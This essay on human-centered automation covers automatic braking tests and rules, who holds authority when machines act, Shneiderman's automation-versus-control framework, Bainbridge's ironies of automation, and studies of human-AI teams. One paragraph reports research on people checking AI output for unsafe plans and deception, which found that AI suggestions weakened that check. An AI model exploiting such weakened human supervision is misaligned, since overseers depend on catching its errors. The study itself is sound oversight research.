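### Automatic braking in 2026

Regulators were warier of automatic braking than the drivers in the simulator. Inagaki wrote in 2011 that manufacturers in Japan had designed their systems to soften collisions instead of avoiding them, because the authorities were concerned that drivers would rely on the brakes and stop paying attention. Inagaki answered that emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, so a driver gains nothing by relying on it. Cruise control is different because it frees the driver to relax or look for a turning. This is a good answer to the concern about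 deliberate reliance, but drivers might still become slightly less careful without deciding to.

According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have met a voluntary pledge to fit automatic braking to nearly all the vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States.

Automatic emergency braking still misses dangers. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) describes tests of four 2026 models by the American motoring organization AAA. The cars avoided collisions in standardized intersection scenarios, but three of the four crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. In Germany, Autohaus' *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* describes a test of six current cars whose emergency braking had trouble with pedestrians wearing reflective clothing in the dark, although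 such clothing makes them easier for people to see.

These tests give evidence about P(danger detected). A public figure for false braking is much harder to find. A few planned runs on a test track are unlikely to produce one, because an error that is rare in ordinary traffic may take many thousands of miles to appear. Without that figure, nobody can fill in the bottom row of the table with real numbers.

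In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the deadline for its stricter automatic braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031. The rule covers braking at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" and that drivers need systems they can trust. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous, but neither side argued that a car should wait for the driver's order before it brakes.

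### Authority and responsibility

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances." Inagaki and Sheridan observed that automatic braking is not permissible if a human must always be in control. They also thought it might be unwise to blame an operator who had almost no time to act merely because that operator formally had full authority.

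If responsibility requires authority, as Billings argued, designers can give the operator full authority, or someone else can take responsibility for what the machine does. Billings assumed that pilots would remain responsible and concluded that they must be in command. But when a car brakes by itself for no reason, it seems fairer to hold the manufacturer responsible than to assume the driver is.

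It may be hard to tell whose decision caused an accident. Sheridan wrote in 2014 that when hardware fails, investigators can usually detect the failure and blame the automation or the people who designed, installed or maintained it. More often the situation is "murky", with unusual weather or traffic, software not designed for exactly those conditions, and an operator who slightly misunderstood what the automation was doing. Even with an off switch, people may take much longer than the designers expect to work out what has gone wrong and recover control. Sheridan wanted system developers to have a policy with clear guidelines "allocating authority and responsibility."

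Such a policy would need to cover timing. Sheridan thought that automation "had better take control" when an operator misses a well-defined window for acting, if only to give the operator time to recover. But he asked how long the automation should wait, and he was unsure whether anyone could define such situations well. Billings's exception had the same problem 23 years earlier.

A computer simulation that Inagaki described in 2006 suggests that waiting for the driver to respond can lead to collisions. The simulated drivers had grown inattentive because their cruise control worked so well, and then the car ahead braked hard. Cars that only sounded an alert had significantly more collisions than cars that braked if the driver failed to respond in a set time. Cars that braked as soon as the alert sounded had none. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how attention fades. Braking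 immediately also gives the driver no chance to cancel a false alarm.

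## Whether the phrase contradicts itself

A car that brakes without waiting for its driver takes a decision out of the driver's hands, yet Inagaki and Sheridan thought it could still count as human-centered automation. A skeptic might answer that the phrase now covers its own opposite. The title of Sheridan's 1995 paper hints at a charge like this, although the abstract does not spell it out. One way to reconstruct the argument, in words that are not Sheridan's, is:

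1. Automating a function moves it from a person to a machine.
2. A system is centered on people only to the extent that they control what it does.
3. Moving a function to a machine reduces their control.

It follows that the more a designer automates, the less human-centered the system becomes. The first premise is little more than the definition of automation, so the argument depends on the other two.

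### Whether people have to be in control

Some meanings of the phrase do not require human control. If a human-centered system is one that reduces human error or the resulting harm, an airbag qualifies. Shneiderman lists airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers among the devices that combine high automation with low human control because nobody has time to intervene. Requiring the driver to press a button during a crash would give people more control of the airbag, but it wouldn't make the airbag more human-centered.

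Researchers who use the term today don't agree about control either. Mattsson, Thylén and Stahre (2026), in *Defining Human-centredness*, reviewed 72 papers on human-centeredness in industry and found that 60 didn't define it. One definition they found calls for AI tools that are more "intuitive, empathetic, and aligned with human values and needs", but doesn't mention control. Another calls for designers to extend people's abilities "while maintaining human control".

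However, if we reject the second premise and require only that a system be good for people, then almost any machine worth having can be human-centered, including a fully autonomous one. The premise is true of Billings's version of the phrase, which puts human command first. The looser versions avoid the contradiction mainly by requiring less.

### Control of what?

Shneiderman's objection to the ten-level scale also applies to the third premise. Shneiderman, who admits having repeated the scale in a textbook, calls its single dimension "mind-limiting" and proposes treating automation and human control as separate dimensions.

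A thermostat, for example, holds a room at the temperature the resident chooses. Elevator passengers pick a floor, and the elevator takes them there. A dishwasher runs on its own, but the user selects the cycle and can stop it to add another plate. A phone camera focuses automatically, but if it focuses on a bush, the user can tap the person behind it to change the focus.

Shneiderman works the idea out most fully for devices that give painkillers to patients after surgery:

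| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Low patient control | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount | A machine sets the dose from the time of day and body sensors |
| High patient control | The patient squeezes a trigger for more, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes to prevent overdoses | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine works out a suitable dose and prevents overdoses |

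Shneiderman prefers the design at the bottom right. But it gives the patient less control than the simple trigger does, because the machine now chooses the dose. In return, the patient gets better control of the pain, assuming the machine chooses well. A person can gain control over goals while losing control over moment-to-moment action. The same is true of the elevator, whose passengers have no say over its speed or braking.

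I think this is where the logical argument fails.

The third premise is true almost by definition if "control" means moment-to-moment control. The second is more plausible if "control" means control over goals, since elevator passengers care whether they reach the right floor, not who runs the motor. The two premises are therefore persuasive together only if "control" changes meaning between them.

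However, Shneiderman's examples favor the argument because most are well-understood tasks. Shneiderman still wants researchers to develop objective measures of control, so the claim that a camera's user has a "high" level of it is a judgment. Shneiderman also rates the self-driving cars of 2020 as highly automated with inadequate human control, so automation can reduce control even if it doesn't have to. The automatic elevator gave passengers more control by replacing the human operator who used to have it.

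Shneiderman also overstates the problem with the ten-level scale. From level 2 to level 4, the computer offers increasing help while the person still chooses and acts. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan's 2000 comment that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

Two years before that comment, the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) had split the scale into information, decision and action. Information automation includes filtering and combining data. The level of decision automation depends on how far the computer restricts the controller's choices, and action is either manual or automatic. The panel recommended high levels of automation for information, but for decisions only where there was little uncertainty or risk. Elsewhere, it recommended that the computer only suggest a preferred option and that the controller carry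 it out by hand or by voice, which would encourage the controller to review it first.

A system built this way could be heavily automated and still leave the decision to the controller, provided the controller actually reviews what the computer suggests. Even then, a computer that filters the information influences the decision.

### Monitoring and taking over

Unlike an elevator passenger, a pilot or plant operator may have to take over from the automation, and control over goals is not much help then. This practical form of the charge of contradiction is much closer to Sheridan's second complaint in the 1995 abstract.

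Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why people might do badly at monitoring and taking over. Physical skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automated process may control it like a beginner, making it oscillate around its target. But operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal. They also need time to understand what the process is doing. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

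Monitoring is no easier. Vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Decisions are a worse problem. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

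Bainbridge's paradox is that automation gives the operator a job that only somebody already controlling the process could do. This comes closer to a real contradiction than the three-step argument does, but Bainbridge suggested remedies. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on simulators, and the plant could shut itself down automatically where that is simple and cheap. These remedies cost money, and Bainbridge noted that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. The system may work if the company pays for that training, but otherwise it relies on a person who can't do the job.

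Sheridan's example of the Asiana crash only partly fits Bainbridge's account, because the pilot was busy changing modes, not just watching. The crew tried to abandon the landing at 100 feet, but it was too late. Investigators attributed the crash to the crew's expectations, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Sheridan accepted more training as one answer but also asked whether the automation was too complex for a busy crew to understand. If it was, simpler modes might have prevented the crash, whereas no redesign will enable people to stay attentive to an unchanging display for hours.

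The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are an even clearer case of bad design. According to *The ironies of human factors*, software the pilots did not know existed put the aircraft into a dive. The pilots were therefore unlikely to be good at taking over from it.

### Whether people and machines do better together

A system might do better without people if they supervise machines badly, but Sheridan disagreed. In the undated statement *Automation*, he wrote that "some combination of humans and automatic machines" is better than either alone, and that this usually means the human acts as supervisor. The evidence supports the first claim much more strongly than the second.

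Most of the recent evidence comes from experiments with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

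The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments, people alone classified 81% of bird photographs correctly and an AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. This is a problem for human supervision of automation, because engineers usually automate a task when the machine does it better.

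Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Participants typically did about 30 trials in a single session, with no practice, and were never told whether they had been right. Among studies in which the AI explained its answers, human–AI combinations tended to do better than the better partner alone if participants also got feedback (by 0.3) and worse if they didn't (by 0.31). The range of uncertainty for the estimate with feedback includes zero, and no study directly compared feedback with no feedback. But the pattern fits Bainbridge's point that operators' knowledge develops only through use and feedback.

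Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better partner. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this may reflect other differences between the studies.

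*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a supervisor's job, with tasks such as recognizing unsafe plans and deception. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and an AI model 65.3%, but they made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%. Help from the AI made people less useful as a check on it. When the groups saw the model's three leading answers with reasons, their accuracy on questions it got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Automatic methods of choosing between the human and AI answers did slightly worse, on average, than using the better source for every question. The study also left out tasks that were easy for the models, so people would probably have had less to correct in a more typical set.

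Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a gain of only 0.4 percentage points from combining human and AI answers. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers on hard questions raised accuracy, mostly because people adopted correct suggestions, not because they overrode wrong ones.

Some combinations of people and machines do work. In a stock-ordering experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people advised by a language model did about 10% better than the better of the two working alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined medical professionals and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because their different errors canceled out. These groups pooled opinions, which is a different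 job from supervising a machine.

Sheridan was therefore right that some combinations of person and machine do better than either alone, but making the person the supervisor does not reliably produce such a combination. The experiments mostly measure performance in ordinary cases, though, so they leave out much of what a supervisor is for. A supervisor may be worth having for one failure in many years that the designers never imagined, like the engine failure at Sioux City.

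### Human-centred AI

The same dispute has moved to "human-centred AI". Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, quotes several differing definitions. Yvonne Rogers, who studies how people use computers, wants AI to enhance human capacities "rather than replacing them through automation". Her definition would make "human-centered automation" very nearly an oxymoron. IBM's researchers want to "preserve human control", while a European Union document stresses human dignity and fundamental rights.

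Guest argues that AI cannot be anything other than human-centred. On Guest's definition, AI is any relationship in which a machine appears to do some of people's cognitive labor, so even an abacus or an alarm clock can be part of one. A person is always involved, such as the user, the programmer or a badly paid worker who corrects a chatbot's output. On this view, the phrase is redundant rather than contradictory.

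A label that fits all AI can't be used to separate good systems from bad ones, so Guest sorts them by their effect on people. An abacus enhances its user's abilities. The alarm clock replaced the "knocker-upper", who was paid to wake workers, and Guest considers that neutral. Harmful systems displace people's skills, as when a child uses a calculator instead of learning to add. Guest puts language models, image generators and chatbots in this group. That seems too sweeping, because Guest allows that a calculator can help an adult who already knows arithmetic, and a chatbot's effect on skill presumably depends on its user too.

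Guest's test is about skill, while IBM's definition and many political statements are about control. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in November 2026 that humans must remain in control of AI, which could mean that people should set the goals, approve each action or just be able to switch the system off.
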